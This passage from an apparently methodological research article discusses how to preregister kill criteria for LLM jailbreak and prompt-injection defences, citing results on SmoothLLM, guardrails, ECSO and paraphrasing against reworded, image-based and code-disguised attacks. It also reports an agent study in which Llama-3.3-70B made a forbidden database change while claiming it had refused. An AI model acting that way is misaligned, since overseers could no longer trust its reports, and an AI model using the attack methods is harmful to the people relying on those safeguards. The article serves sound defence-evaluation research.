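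SmoothLLM works only if changing a few characters disables the attack. Such changes easily break a garbled string, but a harmful request rewritten in ordinary language keeps its meaning. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested SmoothLLM against these rewritten requests on six models and found no significant improvement on any. Attack success rose from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 and from 0% to 4% on a DeepSeek model. It fell from 56% to 49% on Granite, but that drop could easily be due to chance.

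*ChannelGuard* (2026) found the opposite with reworded attacks on systems made of several cooperating models. SmoothLLM reduced attack success from 67% to 20% on GPT-5, from 63% to 13% on a Qwen model and from 57% to 17% on a Llama model. Each rate comes from only 30 attempts, but the drops are large and appear on all three models. Both papers tested several models and reached opposite conclusions, so testing several models was not enough to settle whether SmoothLLM stops reworded attacks. Tests also have to vary the type of attack and the system around the model.

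The defence that *ChannelGuard* proposes has a clearer limit. It compares text with a list of known attack phrases, and it reduced direct prompt injection from 80% to 3% on Qwen and from 77% to 10% on Llama. The paper reports that the defence did almost nothing against reworded attacks on any of the three models. These results support a claim about attacks that resemble the listed phrases, but attackers can use other wording.

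Paraphrasing, the defence in the email example, has similar gaps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it on Gemini 2.0 with three automated attack methods that were not adapted to the defence. The attacks succeeded 53%, 18% and 77% of the time. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), adapting the attack to paraphrasing raised its success rate on a small Llama model from 8% to 54%.

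### The text that a guardrail reads

A guardrail is a separate program that inspects each request and either blocks it or passes it to the model. When a guarded system refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the guardrail or from the model's own safety training. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the two separately. This is easy for whoever runs the test, because a blocked request always produces the same fixed sentence and never reaches the model. If the guardrail blocks G requests and the model refuses M of the rest, the guardrail's share of the refusals is

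G / (G + M).

They measured the share for one text-only guardrail in front of two open-weight models, with 100 harmful requests in each test.

| What the guardrail received | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
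| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two settings occur in real use, because a guardrail that could read the plain request, as in the third, would already have defeated the disguise.

The 0% result also shows how testing on a single model can mislead. InternVL3-8B refuses most plainly harmful requests without a guardrail. With a text-only guardrail added, the system refused 91 of 100 such requests sent as images, although the guardrail blocked none of them. Pixtral-12B usually answers such requests. Its attack success rate was 60% with no guardrail, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with one that reads images. A team that tested only InternVL3-8B, and never tested it without a guardrail, could have credited the guardrail with the model's own refusals.

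Whether another defence, ECSO, seemed to work also depended on the choice of text. ECSO drafts an answer and checks it for harm. If the draft fails, ECSO has the model describe the attached image in words and answer again from the description. Three of these steps have a slot for the user's request, and the evaluator chooses what text goes into it. In the tests below, each request came with an unrelated image so that ECSO would run all its steps. The figures are attack success rates.

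| Model and disguise | No defence | ECSO, slots filled with the plain request | ECSO, slots filled with what the attacker sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, computer code | 50% | 12% | 48% |
| InternVL3-8B, formal logic | 50% | 26% | 43% |
| Pixtral-12B, computer code | 53% | 29% | 52% |
| Pixtral-12B, formal logic | 43% | 35% | 47% |

ECSO's benefit is significant in three of the four tests when the slots contain the plain request, but in none when they contain the attacker's text, although the attack, the requests, the defence and the judge are the same. The benefit therefore depends on the plain request, which ECSO would not have in use, so the results do not support even a narrow claim about deployed systems.

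Zhang and colleagues had registered a prediction that the plain request would help ECSO mainly at the step that checks for harm. Using the plain request only at that step made no significant difference in any of the four tests. Using it only for the final answer lowered attack success by 18 and 26 points in the two tests with the code disguise. The plain request had replaced the disguised attack in the prompt that the model finally answered, without improving detection, so the test was no longer measuring resistance to that attack.

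SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases the input and takes a majority vote, gave nearly the same results whichever text filled its slot. It cut attack success with the code disguise from 57% to 2% on one model and from 60% to 2% on the other. With the formal logic disguise, it cut success only from 39% to 30% and from 51% to 47%. A narrow claim about the code disguise is justified because the setting can occur and the benefit appears on both models, but an attacker can switch to formal logic.

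The error is easy to make. ECSO's released code fills every step from a single field, so it cannot distinguish what the attacker sent from the plain request recorded in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found a similar risk in other released test code, but found no published result that had been inflated by it. Their measurements cover two open-weight models and two disguises, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The defences ranked in the same order in a second run. A kill criterion for a defence with internal steps should specify what each step receives and allow only text that the step would receive in use.

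### A large effect in one trained model

Even a careful preregistered test can measure a peculiarity of one trained model, and a defence tested on only one model has this problem. In a study outside defence research, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel, a system that learns to predict how a simple scene will change and uses the predictions to plan movements. The scene has two rooms joined by a door. A published critique implied that the planner would do worse when the goal was in the other room, because reaching the door may first mean moving away from the goal.

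Singh matched 110 goals in the same room with 110 in the other room at almost exactly the same distance. Before the test, Singh committed the list of goals and the decision rules to a project repository. The design had an 82% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. A route-finder that knew the true positions reached all 220 goals, so none was impossible to reach.

| Version tested | Same room | Other room | Difference and 95% interval |
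|---|---|---|---|
| First model, as registered | 79.1% | 40.0% | +39.1 (27.2 to 51.0) |
| First model, with the scale of its actions corrected | 74.5% | 61.8% | +12.7 (0.5 to 24.9) |
| Second model, trained with a corrected data pipeline | 14.5% | 20.9% | -6.4 (-16.4 to 3.7) |

The registered result had a p-value of about 3 in 100 million. The effect shrank by two thirds when Singh corrected how the planner passed actions to the same model, and it disappeared on the second model. The interval for the second model rules out the 20-point difference the study was designed to find. It does not show that the effect reversed, and the second model reached so few goals of either kind that a real difference could be hard to see. The two models also differed in several training settings, so comparing them does not show how much the effect would vary between two runs of the same training recipe.

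Singh concludes that an effect measured on one trained model belongs to that model until other models show it too. The p-value could not warn of this, because it describes only the uncertainty from the choice of goals. If true effects vary between models with variance τ², and measurement error on n trials adds σ²/n, then the average over k models has a variance of about

(τ² + σ²/n) / k.

With one model, more trials reduce only the second term. A defence team that runs 10,000 attacks on one model learns that model's attack success rate precisely but has no estimate of τ².

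### How many models have to show the benefit

Testing more models creates the opposite risk, that one of them will show a benefit by chance. Suppose a team tests a defence on five models, using a one-sided test at the 5% level on each, and the tests are independent. A useless defence has a 0.95 chance of showing no benefit on any one model, so the chance that it looks effective somewhere is

1 - 0.95⁵ = 0.23.

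If the defence works on all five models and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the chance that all five tests detect it is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The chance that exactly four detect it is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 0.41, so the chance that at least four do is 0.74.

| Models that must show a benefit | Useless defence passes | Working defence passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 23% | Over 99.9% |
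| At least 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 94% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 74% |
| All 5 | Less than 0.0001% | 33% |

A criterion that rejects a defence only if none of five models shows a benefit lets nearly a quarter of useless defences through. If the team also tries five transforms on each model, it has 25 chances of a false positive, and the share of useless defences that pass rises to 72%. Requiring success on all five models makes false positives rarer, but it rejects about two in three defences that work on every model. To give such a defence an 80% chance of passing, each test would need about a 96% chance of detecting the effect, which takes roughly 1.8 times as many attempts per model.

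The three-of-five rule looks best in the table, which covers only defences that work on all five models or on none. A defence that works on exactly three models would pass a three-of-five rule 55% of the time and a four-of-five rule only 5% of the time. Three of five is enough to claim that a defence works on most of the models tested. Four of five is safer for claiming that it works on models in general, but it needs larger tests to avoid rejecting a good defence by chance.

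Before claiming that a defence works better on one model than on another, a team needs to test the difference between the two effects directly. Finding a significant benefit on only one of the models is not enough. Suppose attack success falls from 60% to 45% on one model and from 60% to 50% on another, with 100 attempts in each condition. Only the first fall is significant, but the two falls differ by just 5 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points.

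The least realistic assumption is that the tests are independent. Models often share training data or a developer, and a study usually applies the same attack and judge to all of them. If the five tests always agreed, every rule in the table would pass a useless defence 5% of the time and a working one 80% of the time, so testing four more models would add nothing. A shared mistake is worse, because it can make a useless defence pass on every model. For example, ECSO would have met a three-of-four rule with the plain request in its slots. The validity checks therefore have to come before counting passes, and five versions of one model should not count as five models.

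Long lists of conditions can make support almost impossible. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), a registered study outside security, required 27 criteria to hold under two data transforms and in both stages of the study, 108 evaluations in all. Under rules set in advance, an effect that survived only one transform would not count as support. If every evaluation had an independent 99% chance of passing, all 108 would pass only 34% of the time. In this study 89 of the 108 failed, so strictness did not decide the outcome.

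Authors can also state the breadth of a claim without setting a minimum. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) states that one claim holds on "m of 4" models, with m filled in from the results. This wording describes the evidence accurately, but it becomes a kill criterion only if the authors also set the smallest m at which they would keep the claim. The authors wrote the plan containing the paper's kill thresholds after seeing one model's results, and they do not call the study preregistered.

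*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of memory in software agents, names one main comparison in advance. Its rules let results on a second model support separate claims about transfer, but those results can't replace the main result or be pooled with it. A defence team that names its main model beforehand keeps the risk of a false claim about that model at 5%, however many other models it tests.

If the team names no main model and finds a benefit only on model C, it can still claim a benefit for that model if a second test on it, with new attacks, confirms the result. A useless defence would look effective on at least one of five models 23% of the time, but it would pass the second test only 5% of those times, so the overall risk of a false claim is about 1%. For the email assistant, the criterion could read: "We will drop the general claim unless at least four of the five named models show a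 benefit, and we will claim a benefit for a single model only if a second test confirms it."

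## What becomes of the paper when a kill criterion is met

When a kill criterion is met, authors have to drop or narrow a claim, but they still choose how to describe the result. A team whose defence has failed could call it "promising" or put the one good result in the title. Some researchers therefore decide in advance what they may write after each possible result. Four single-author preprints from 2026 show how this works, though they come from wider machine-learning research and none tests a defence.

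### Sentences written before the result

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, tested whether the layout of a text affects the programs that language models write from it. Two OpenAI models turned five short psychological theories into sets of equations, working either from ordinary sentences or from the same statements set out under labels. Panossian predicted that the labels would make the two models' programs behave more alike, and fixed the wording for each verdict before the experiment.

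| Result | What the paper may state |
|---|---|
| Every criterion met | A prepared conclusion, limited to the models, theories and layouts tested |
| Valid run, at least one criterion missed | That the hypothesis "was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions" (SPECFORM is the study's name), followed by every failed criterion and the estimates |
| A rule on data integrity or execution broken | That the study was invalid and why, with no scientific conclusion |

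Panossian sealed the plan on 4 August 2026 with timestamps from outside services. A public random number, issued later by the US standards institute NIST, decided which texts got which layout. An outsider can therefore check that the plan came first. But a timestamp cannot rule out other plans, and Panossian discloses three earlier, unsuccessful attempts at sealing.

The combined claim failed, passing 19 of 108 criterion evaluations. One result could still have been presented as the main finding. When the test changed two inputs at once, the labelled layout brought the programs closer together by 0.52 on a scale from -2 to 2, with a p-value of about 0.001. But when Panossian replaced the measured values with their ranks, the figure was 0.07, below the required 0.15. The paper therefore reports this result as a detail of a failed test.

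Panossian did use some discretion elsewhere. In the second of the study's two stages, three analysis runs timed out and had to start again, which broke a registered rule of one attempt per sample. The software marked the stage "invalid", so the third row of the table would apply. Panossian judged that the timeouts had not affected the data and reported a valid failure instead. That judgement is plausible, and it hardly matters here because the first stage had failed anyway. But Panossian had fixed the order of the checks so that nobody could decide afterwards whether a fault was serious, and the same judgement would have let the claim stand if both stages had met their criteria.

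Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, also wrote a claim template for each outcome. Xun recorded hashes of the thresholds and templates, but the log was private until it was released with the paper, so readers have to trust Xun for the dates. The study concerned a small language model that holds information about cause and effect but does not use it in its answers. Xun first looked for where the model holds this information, then tried to make the information influence the answers.

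The search succeeded. Copying internal values at the right place from one run of the model to another restored, on average, 89% of the target behaviour. The second part, which used a detector to decide when to intervene, failed because a measure of the remaining error had to fall to 0.08 but stayed at 0.38. Under the template for this outcome, Xun could state that the information had a known location but that the method had not made it affect the model's behaviour.

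That sentence was correct, but it gave no reason for the failure. Xun's first explanation, recorded in the log, was that the intervention disturbed the model without helping. Xun then checked the individual answers and found that this was wrong. The intervention had never run, because the detector had not triggered once in the 2,400 cases that needed it.

Xun registered a further experiment without the detector. The error fell to 0.31 at half strength and 0.26 at full strength, still far above 0.08. Under the plan, this verdict ruled out the next experiment, and Xun did not run it. But the template for the verdict was too broad. It described the whole family of linear interventions at that place in the model as "bounded", meaning that none could do the job. Xun had tried only two strengths and nothing above full strength, and the error was still falling between the two. Writing a verdict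 in advance prevents authors from improving it to suit the result, but they can still write one that goes beyond what the experiment can show. They need to check each template against the planned data while drafting it.

### A favourite finding demoted

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave AI agents tasks in a simulated business database and compared its contents before and after each run to see what damage they had done. One task asked the agent to advance a change that needed a committee's approval. No approval was on record, so the agent should have stopped. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama-3.3-70B made the forbidden change but said it had refused, so anyone who read only the transcript would have counted those runs as safe.

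Khurdi's preferred headline was that agents in general disguise damage as refusal. The plan, fixed before any test on a reserved set of models, named two results that would decide its fate:

- The finding would stand if at least one large reserved model showed the same pattern in at least 4 of 16 runs, and more often than any other kind of damage.
- Khurdi would demote it if both large reserved models could do the task but caused damage in other ways, with false refusals absent or nearly absent.

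OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caused damage in 12 of 32 runs and never claimed to have refused. DeepSeek-v3.2 caused damage in 4 of 32 and claimed a refusal once. Khurdi therefore demoted the finding to a pattern seen in one model family, but kept it in the paper as evidence that testers should inspect the database as well as the transcript. The Llama result is enough to support that narrower point because it shows that a transcript can be wrong about what a model did.

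A second rule limited the paper's main statistic. Agents often caused damage in only some of their attempts at a task, so a single clean run could give false reassurance. For every pairing of a model with a task that had produced damage at least once, Khurdi calculated how often one run would have looked clean. The rate was 80% for 13 pairs from the models used in development, and 57.5% for 5 pairs from the reserved models. The plan required at least 8 pairs from the reserved models, so the second figure could not count as confirmation.

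Adding weaker models would easily have supplied the missing pairs, since the smallest model caused damage on 7 of the 20 tasks and each of the four most capable did so on only one. Khurdi declined because this would have met the stated minimum but defeated its purpose. An author who picks extra models because they are likely to produce the missing cases is also choosing when the test counts. A defence team would do the same if it kept adding models that respond well to its defence until enough of them showed a benefit. Khurdi also left out two pairs from newer models that the plan had labelled exploratory, and published the 57.5% only as a description.

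The plan still had a weakness, because it required a "pooled" rate above 50% without specifying how to pool. The rate is 57.5% if each pair counts equally and 49.4% if pairs with more damage count for more. Khurdi reports both but treats the first as the main figure. The plan also required a rerun of any test in which more than 20% of runs ended in errors. Khurdi broke this rule by keeping two such tests from the reserved models without rerunning them, which weakened the result by lowering the main figure from 62.5% to 57.5%.

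### Failures that changed the method

Kill criteria can also remove parts of a project while its main claim survives. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) set out to predict when a model will acquire an ability during training. In the language-model experiments, the ability was continuing a repeated sequence by copying it, and the warning sign was a component that forms earlier and attends to the previous word or symbol. Howe lists four kill criteria that were met and several lesser predictions that failed. The table gives all four met criteria and three of the lesser failures.

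| What failed | What went wrong | What Howe changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kill criterion: forecasts with at most 5% false alarms on arithmetic tasks | Runs that could never acquire the ability gave stronger warning signs than runs that did | Built runs in which the ability could not appear, to measure false alarms |
| Kill criterion: alarm settings that carry over between kinds of task | Settings fitted on one kind failed on the other, in both directions | Relied on known mechanisms instead of fitted settings |
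| Kill criterion: a probe that needs no labelled data | It mostly detected the experimenter's own interventions | Dropped the probe |
| Kill criterion: one outside factor that sets the time between warning and ability | Halving the learning rate and halving the batch size each more than doubled that time | Replaced a fixed wait of 975 training steps with a proportional one |
| The warning sign used alone | It gave false alarms in 10 of 10 runs where the component was useful for something else | Required a change in behaviour as well |
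| Success judged only by ranking runs in the right order | The ordinary training loss ranked them as well, but gave 50 steps' notice instead of 975 | Reported the ranking and the notice together |
| Ability defined as half of a run's highest score | One extreme score distorted the definition | Used a fixed score |

The list is useful to other researchers because it gives the cause of each failure, and several of those causes would apply to a defence. For example, a detector that responds to the tester's own changes could be mistaken for one that recognises attacks.

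Howe's repairs also needed testing. The proportional rule came from looking back over 80 runs, where the ability typically arrived at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning appeared. Howe then fixed a range around that figure and tried it on five new runs with a different learning rate. All five fell within the range, but five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of only about 55%. Howe kept the registrations in a public repository that Howe controlled. Like Howe's rule, a repaired defence needs a fresh test, as the Sabre case showed.

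### Outcomes and permitted claims for a defence paper

A defence team could combine these practices by writing a sentence for every possible outcome before testing begins. Suppose the team with the email assistant tests paraphrasing on five named models. The team requires successful attacks to fall by at least a quarter and accuracy on ordinary emails to fall by no more than five percentage points. R / U is again the attack success rate with the defence divided by the rate without it.

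The team first classifies each model:

- **Protected:** the whole 95% interval for R / U lies below 0.75, and the whole interval for lost accuracy lies below five points.
- **Unprotected:** at least one of the two intervals lies entirely above its limit.
- **Undecided:** anything else. A model also counts as undecided, whatever its intervals, if the attack fails its validity check.

The team then reads the table from the top and stops at the first row that applies.

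| Outcome | When it applies | What the paper may claim | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| General defence | At least four of the five models are protected | Paraphrasing is a useful defence for assistants of this kind against the attacks tested; the paper names any model it did not protect | Protection against attackers outside the threat model |
| Defence for named conditions | One to three models are protected, and a second test with new attacks confirms the benefit | Paraphrasing protects assistants built on the named models against the attacks tested; the paper lists the others as failures or undecided | A general defence, including in the title or abstract |
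| Negative benchmark note | At least four models are unprotected | Paraphrasing missed its registered target on the named models | That paraphrasing has no effect, or that no version of it could work |
| Inconclusive test | Anything else | The test did not settle whether paraphrasing works, and why | That the defence works, or that it has failed |

The second row would have required the kind of narrowing that Russinovich chose to make in *Fool's Gold*. The last row requires the team to report an inconclusive verdict in the paper.

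These rules are stricter than the original one for the email assistant, which used only the observed ratio. That rule led to a negative note, which could truthfully report that paraphrasing had missed its target. Under the new rules, the model would count as undecided after 100 attempts per run because the interval is wide, but as unprotected if 1,000 attempts gave the same percentages. The team can no longer call paraphrasing a defence in either case, but only the larger test would show that the benefit is too small.

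The chosen sentence should appear in the abstract, since many people read only that part. The team should also publish the table so that readers can compare the sentence with the alternatives.

### What a negative benchmark note has to contain

The note must show that the attack works, so that other researchers can tell whether the defence or the test failed. A weak attack can make a defence look worse than it is, as well as better. With only 5 successes in 100 attempts against the undefended assistant, the outcome of a single attempt can decide whether the original kill criterion is met. The note should give the attack's success rate against each undefended model, as both a count and a percentage, and the result of each validity check.

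The paper also has to show that the defence was active. Xun's detector never triggered, and without the records of individual answers, the paper would have attributed the failure to an intervention that had not taken place. For the email assistant, the team could report how many emails the system paraphrased, with examples of the text the assistant received. For a defence that blocks suspicious requests, the team could report how often the block triggered on attacks and on ordinary requests.

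The note should give an interval for every rate and for the ratio. It should also list every criterion with its threshold and result, as Panossian's rules required, because a count of failures does not show whether each miss was narrow or wide.

A paper that reports a failed defence should define the scope of that negative result as carefully as it would a positive one. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) searched inside a language model for traces of the options it had not chosen. In the preregistered test, the search method identified the right option in both halves of a pair only 2% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a simpler method that used the text and the model's choice. Sion does not conclude that the traces are absent, because the search method may have been at fault. A later, exploratory version passed checks that it could detect known signals, but scored only 52.1% where guessing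 would give 50%. Sion still limits the conclusion to the method and models tested. A note reporting that a paraphrasing defence failed should likewise name the paraphrasing model, its instructions, the assistants, the attacks and the number of attempts, because a better paraphraser might succeed.

Finally, the note needs code and data that let others repeat the measurements and test their own defences under the same conditions. Khurdi released the tasks, the verdict on each run behind the reported numbers and a script that recalculates the main statistics. Panossian released both sets of 320 samples, which remain usable even though the hypothesis failed. Attack code may work on products already in use, so a team could warn the affected companies before releasing it, or publish the scoring code and defence and share the attacks only with other researchers on request.

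### Where such papers can appear

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper calling for more negative results in machine learning, distinguish failures of new methods from failures of established ones, which they argue are better regarded and appear in print more often. By that account, a team will find it harder to publish the failure of its own new defence than a break of a well-known one. If the failure goes unpublished, other researchers may spend time and computing power on the same idea.

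Their definition is broader than the one used for a negative benchmark note, because it counts a result as negative whenever the data don't show that a new method is significantly better than existing ones. That would include a test too small to show anything, which belongs in the last row of the outcome table.

Leading conferences have begun to provide for papers on negative results. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors in its main track to choose a type of contribution, and its reviewing guidelines cover the same types. One type is "Negative Results", for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result. A note that only reports a failed defence may therefore not be enough, and the authors would have to investigate the cause. Any explanation they find after seeing the data needs its own test, as Xun's first mistake shows.

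Workshops suit a short note better. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2026) invites papers on methods that fail to follow a policy they were meant to enforce, on unforeseen consequences in agent systems and on faulty evaluation measures, including the use of language models as judges. A failed defence could fit any of these. Karl and colleagues also name *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!*, a NeurIPS workshop that was still active in 2023. In a neighbouring field, ACM SIGCOMM's *ACM Workshop on Negative Results in Network Measurements* (NetNeg, 2026) took papers of up to six pages and abstracts of up to two pages, which would be enough for the main rates, their intervals and a link to the code.

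Journals offer fewer opportunities to publish a failed defence. Karl and colleagues report that an online journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning had seen little activity in recent years. A registered report would suit a defence test best, if the team can find a journal in the field that offers the format. Panossian took the same approach without a journal's prior acceptance. Karl and colleagues add that preregistration had not caught on in machine learning, despite a NeurIPS workshop on it, and blame the field's speed and researchers' need for flexibility.

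Researchers also disagree about how much space failures deserve. *Perspectives on Negative Research Results in Pervasive Computing* (2022) argues that a result refuting earlier work should have a prominent place. For a result showing only that one configuration failed, it raises the possibility of an appendix to a paper with positive results or a separate venue. An appendix would show readers how a successful defence developed, but a team whose only defence failed would have no positive results to publish it with.

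There is little evidence on how reviewers receive such papers. Karl and colleagues rely mainly on argument, and they admit that reviewers had rejected some of their own papers for lacking competitive results. No acceptance rates for papers on failed defences have been found, and the NeurIPS category is too new to tell whether authors will use it for them.

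## Whether committing in advance prevents overclaiming

Authors who fix a kill criterion can no longer decide what counts as failure after seeing the results. Philosophers of science have argued that this makes a surviving claim more credible, and simple arithmetic shows how large the gain could be. The evidence for this gain in practice is weaker. It comes mostly from medicine and psychology, and none of it isolates the effect of committing in advance.

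### What Popper and Mayo require of a test

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he added that researchers must agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation. He was thinking of psychoanalysts, who could explain after the fact any behaviour by a patient. A defence team without a kill criterion can similarly treat failed attacks as evidence that the defence works and dismiss successful ones by saying that the attacker broke the rules or the released code was incomplete.

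Popper knew that people can always rescue a theory from an unwelcome result by adding an assumption or changing a definition. He accepted such a rescue only if it made the theory easier to refute. The repairs to Sabre made the defence harder to refute because they relied on components the paper had not described, so critics had to start again each time.

For Popper, surviving a test shows only that a theory has not failed yet, which is little help to a company deciding whether to install a defence. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives survival more weight. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), she argues that a result supports a claim if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. A weak attack is not a severe test of a defence, because a useless defence would probably survive it too.

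On Mayo's account, a test's severity depends on more than when its threshold was set. A team that picks its threshold after seeing the results can choose one that its defence passes whether or not the defence works, so the test is not severe. But a team can also set an undemanding rule in advance. Some unplanned results are conclusive even without preregistration, as when Carlini's corrected attack on Sabre showed that the claim had failed. Lakens, in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (2019), concludes that preregistration is meant to let others judge how severe a test was.

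### How much a pass is worth

Suppose one in five proposed defences works. Working defences meet a fixed criterion 80% of the time, and useless ones meet it 5% of the time by luck. Of 1,000 proposed defences, 160 of the 200 that work would pass, along with 40 of the 800 that do not. A pass therefore raises the probability that a defence works from 20% to 80%.

Now suppose that teams can adjust their criteria after seeing the results, and that 95% of working defences and 40% of useless ones pass. The passes then include 190 working defences and 320 useless ones, and the probability rises only to about 37%. If p is the probability before the test, a the pass rate of working defences and b the pass rate of useless ones, the probability after a pass is

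p × a / (p × a + (1 - p) × b).

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio a / b, which is 16 in the first case and about 2.4 in the second. If the ratio is 1, a pass leaves the probability at 20%.

A team can reach a false pass rate of 40% without cheating if it has ten independent ways to score its results, each with a 5% chance of passing a useless defence. In practice the options overlap, so it would take more than ten, but a team has many to choose from because it can vary the attacks, judges, models, thresholds and ways of combining scores.

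The drawback of fixing the criterion is that 40 working defences fail instead of 10. The result also depends on the invented figure that one in five defences works. If only one in twenty works, a pass raises the probability that a defence works to 46% under the fixed criterion and 11% under the movable one. A fixed criterion also cannot make up for a weak attack. If 60% of useless defences survive the attack, a pass cannot raise the probability from the original 20% to above 29%, even if every working defence passes.

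Popper and Mayo would both object to this framing, since neither measures evidence by the probability that a theory is true. It is still a convenient way to see what a reader of defence papers loses when authors can change their criteria.

### Why people who are losing carry on

Experiments on escalation of commitment, the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action, suggest that good intentions are not enough. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive who divides research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund in the first round, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. In the second round, all of them divided 20 million imaginary dollars. Responsibility for a failed choice made students spend more on it. They gave the part they had chosen about 13 million on average, compared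 with 8 to 10 million in the other groups.

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways of reducing this tendency. One that helped was setting a minimum result in advance, below which the policy would change, which is close to a kill criterion. However, the participants were again making simulated investments, and the experiment measured how much they spent, not what they claimed about a product. This difference matters because a researcher can stop working on a defence and still exaggerate what it achieved.

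### Evidence from medicine and psychology

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs or dietary supplements. The NHLBI is the US government institute that funds research on heart, lung and blood diseases. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did.

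Over the same period, investigators began registering trials on a public site, where they had to name the main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so their investigators could have reported a success if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

This mechanism is plausible, but the comparison is between two periods that differed in more than registration. By the later period, standard treatment had improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an added benefit, and journals had tightened their reporting rules. Because these changes coincided with registration, the data cannot separate its effect from theirs.

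*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary hypothesis-testing papers from roughly the same period. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is hard to explain without selective publication or flexible analysis, because if each study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only about 80% would succeed even if every hypothesis were correct.

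Registered reports also come with advance review and guaranteed publication, so the gap does not isolate the effect of a fixed plan. Researchers choose the format, perhaps more often for hypotheses they doubt. More than half of the 71 were replications of earlier work, and among the others, 50% of results were positive. The defence registrations of 2026 have neither advance review nor guaranteed publication, so we should not expect the same difference from them.

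Researchers also depart from their plans, often without saying so. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely. One disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) found similar problems in 67 trials, which they checked as five leading medical journals published them. They judged 58 of the reports discrepant enough to need a correction letter, and on average the reports gave 76% of the planned main outcomes correctly. A deviation can be harmless or even an improvement, but readers can't tell unless they compare the paper with the plan.

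In 2023, a group of psychologists reported that new findings replicated well when researchers had used practices such as preregistration and large samples. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted their paper in 2024, partly because it claimed preregistration for analyses that they had not preregistered.

The evidence from machine learning is thinner. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews with machine-learning researchers who had used a registration template for an example prediction exercise. It reports that several of them might have produced biased estimates without the template. This is a judgement about what they might have done, because it does not rest on a comparison with a group that worked without the template.

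The same paper gives an example of how much the choice of task can change a result. If a model predicts whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts, its accuracy is close to 100%, mainly because few posts do. If it predicts the number of reposts, it explains about 35% of the variation. A team could try both tasks and publish only the first result, even when testing on data the model has never seen. Defence researchers face a similar choice when they decide whether a partly harmful reply counts as a successful attack.

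No known study compares preregistered defence papers with unregistered ones. A useful study would have an independent team attack defences from both groups with the same budget and measure how far attack success exceeds the published rate. If the team could break 90% of unregistered defences and 60% of registered ones, the study would need about 32 defences in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and there are not yet enough registered ones. Even with enough defences, the difference might arise because more careful teams are more likely to register, so a convincing study would have to assign registration at random.

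### Whether a good theory makes registration unnecessary

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that the value of a test depends on how well it represents the theory behind it. Fixing the analysis in advance does not make a test of a vague theory more informative, and it adds little when the theory is precise, because a precise theory already determines what the test should be. They also doubt that filling in a plan leads people to better theories.

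A study of training data supports part of their case. In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems whose answers followed two incompatible conventions, to test whether the order of the examples affected which convention the model used. Chen registered two explanations, one based on whether examples of both kinds shared a training batch and the other on the training algorithm's short memory, and both failed. Chen then realised that the theory in the paper had already ruled them out, and describes the experiments as a way "to discover a theorem we already had".

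The objection has less force against the main claim of a defence paper. The claim that paraphrasing cuts attack success by at least a quarter on five named assistants is practical, and a company can use it without knowing why it is true. Explaining the benefit or extending the claim to a sixth assistant requires a theory, and passing a registered threshold does not justify either step.

### Whether it discourages exploration

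Søgaard and colleagues present this dispute as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Socart, who is sceptical of preregistration, and Zeny, who favours it. Socart cites a study of a multilingual language model that found knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have known beforehand which kind of similarity would matter. Socart adds that supervisors will steer students away from such studies if registered work gains prestige. Zeny replies that exploratory work need not be registered, and would welcome a shift towards testing hypotheses.

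Socart also defends some changes of plan. In one example, two researchers expect the same training technique to be the best, but a rival does better on three datasets. One researcher publishes the rival's success as if she had predicted it, while the other searches for datasets until he finds three on which his favourite wins. Socart considers the first course less harmful and thinks that allowing it may make the second less tempting. Zeny answers that the first researcher can simply relabel her finding as exploratory.

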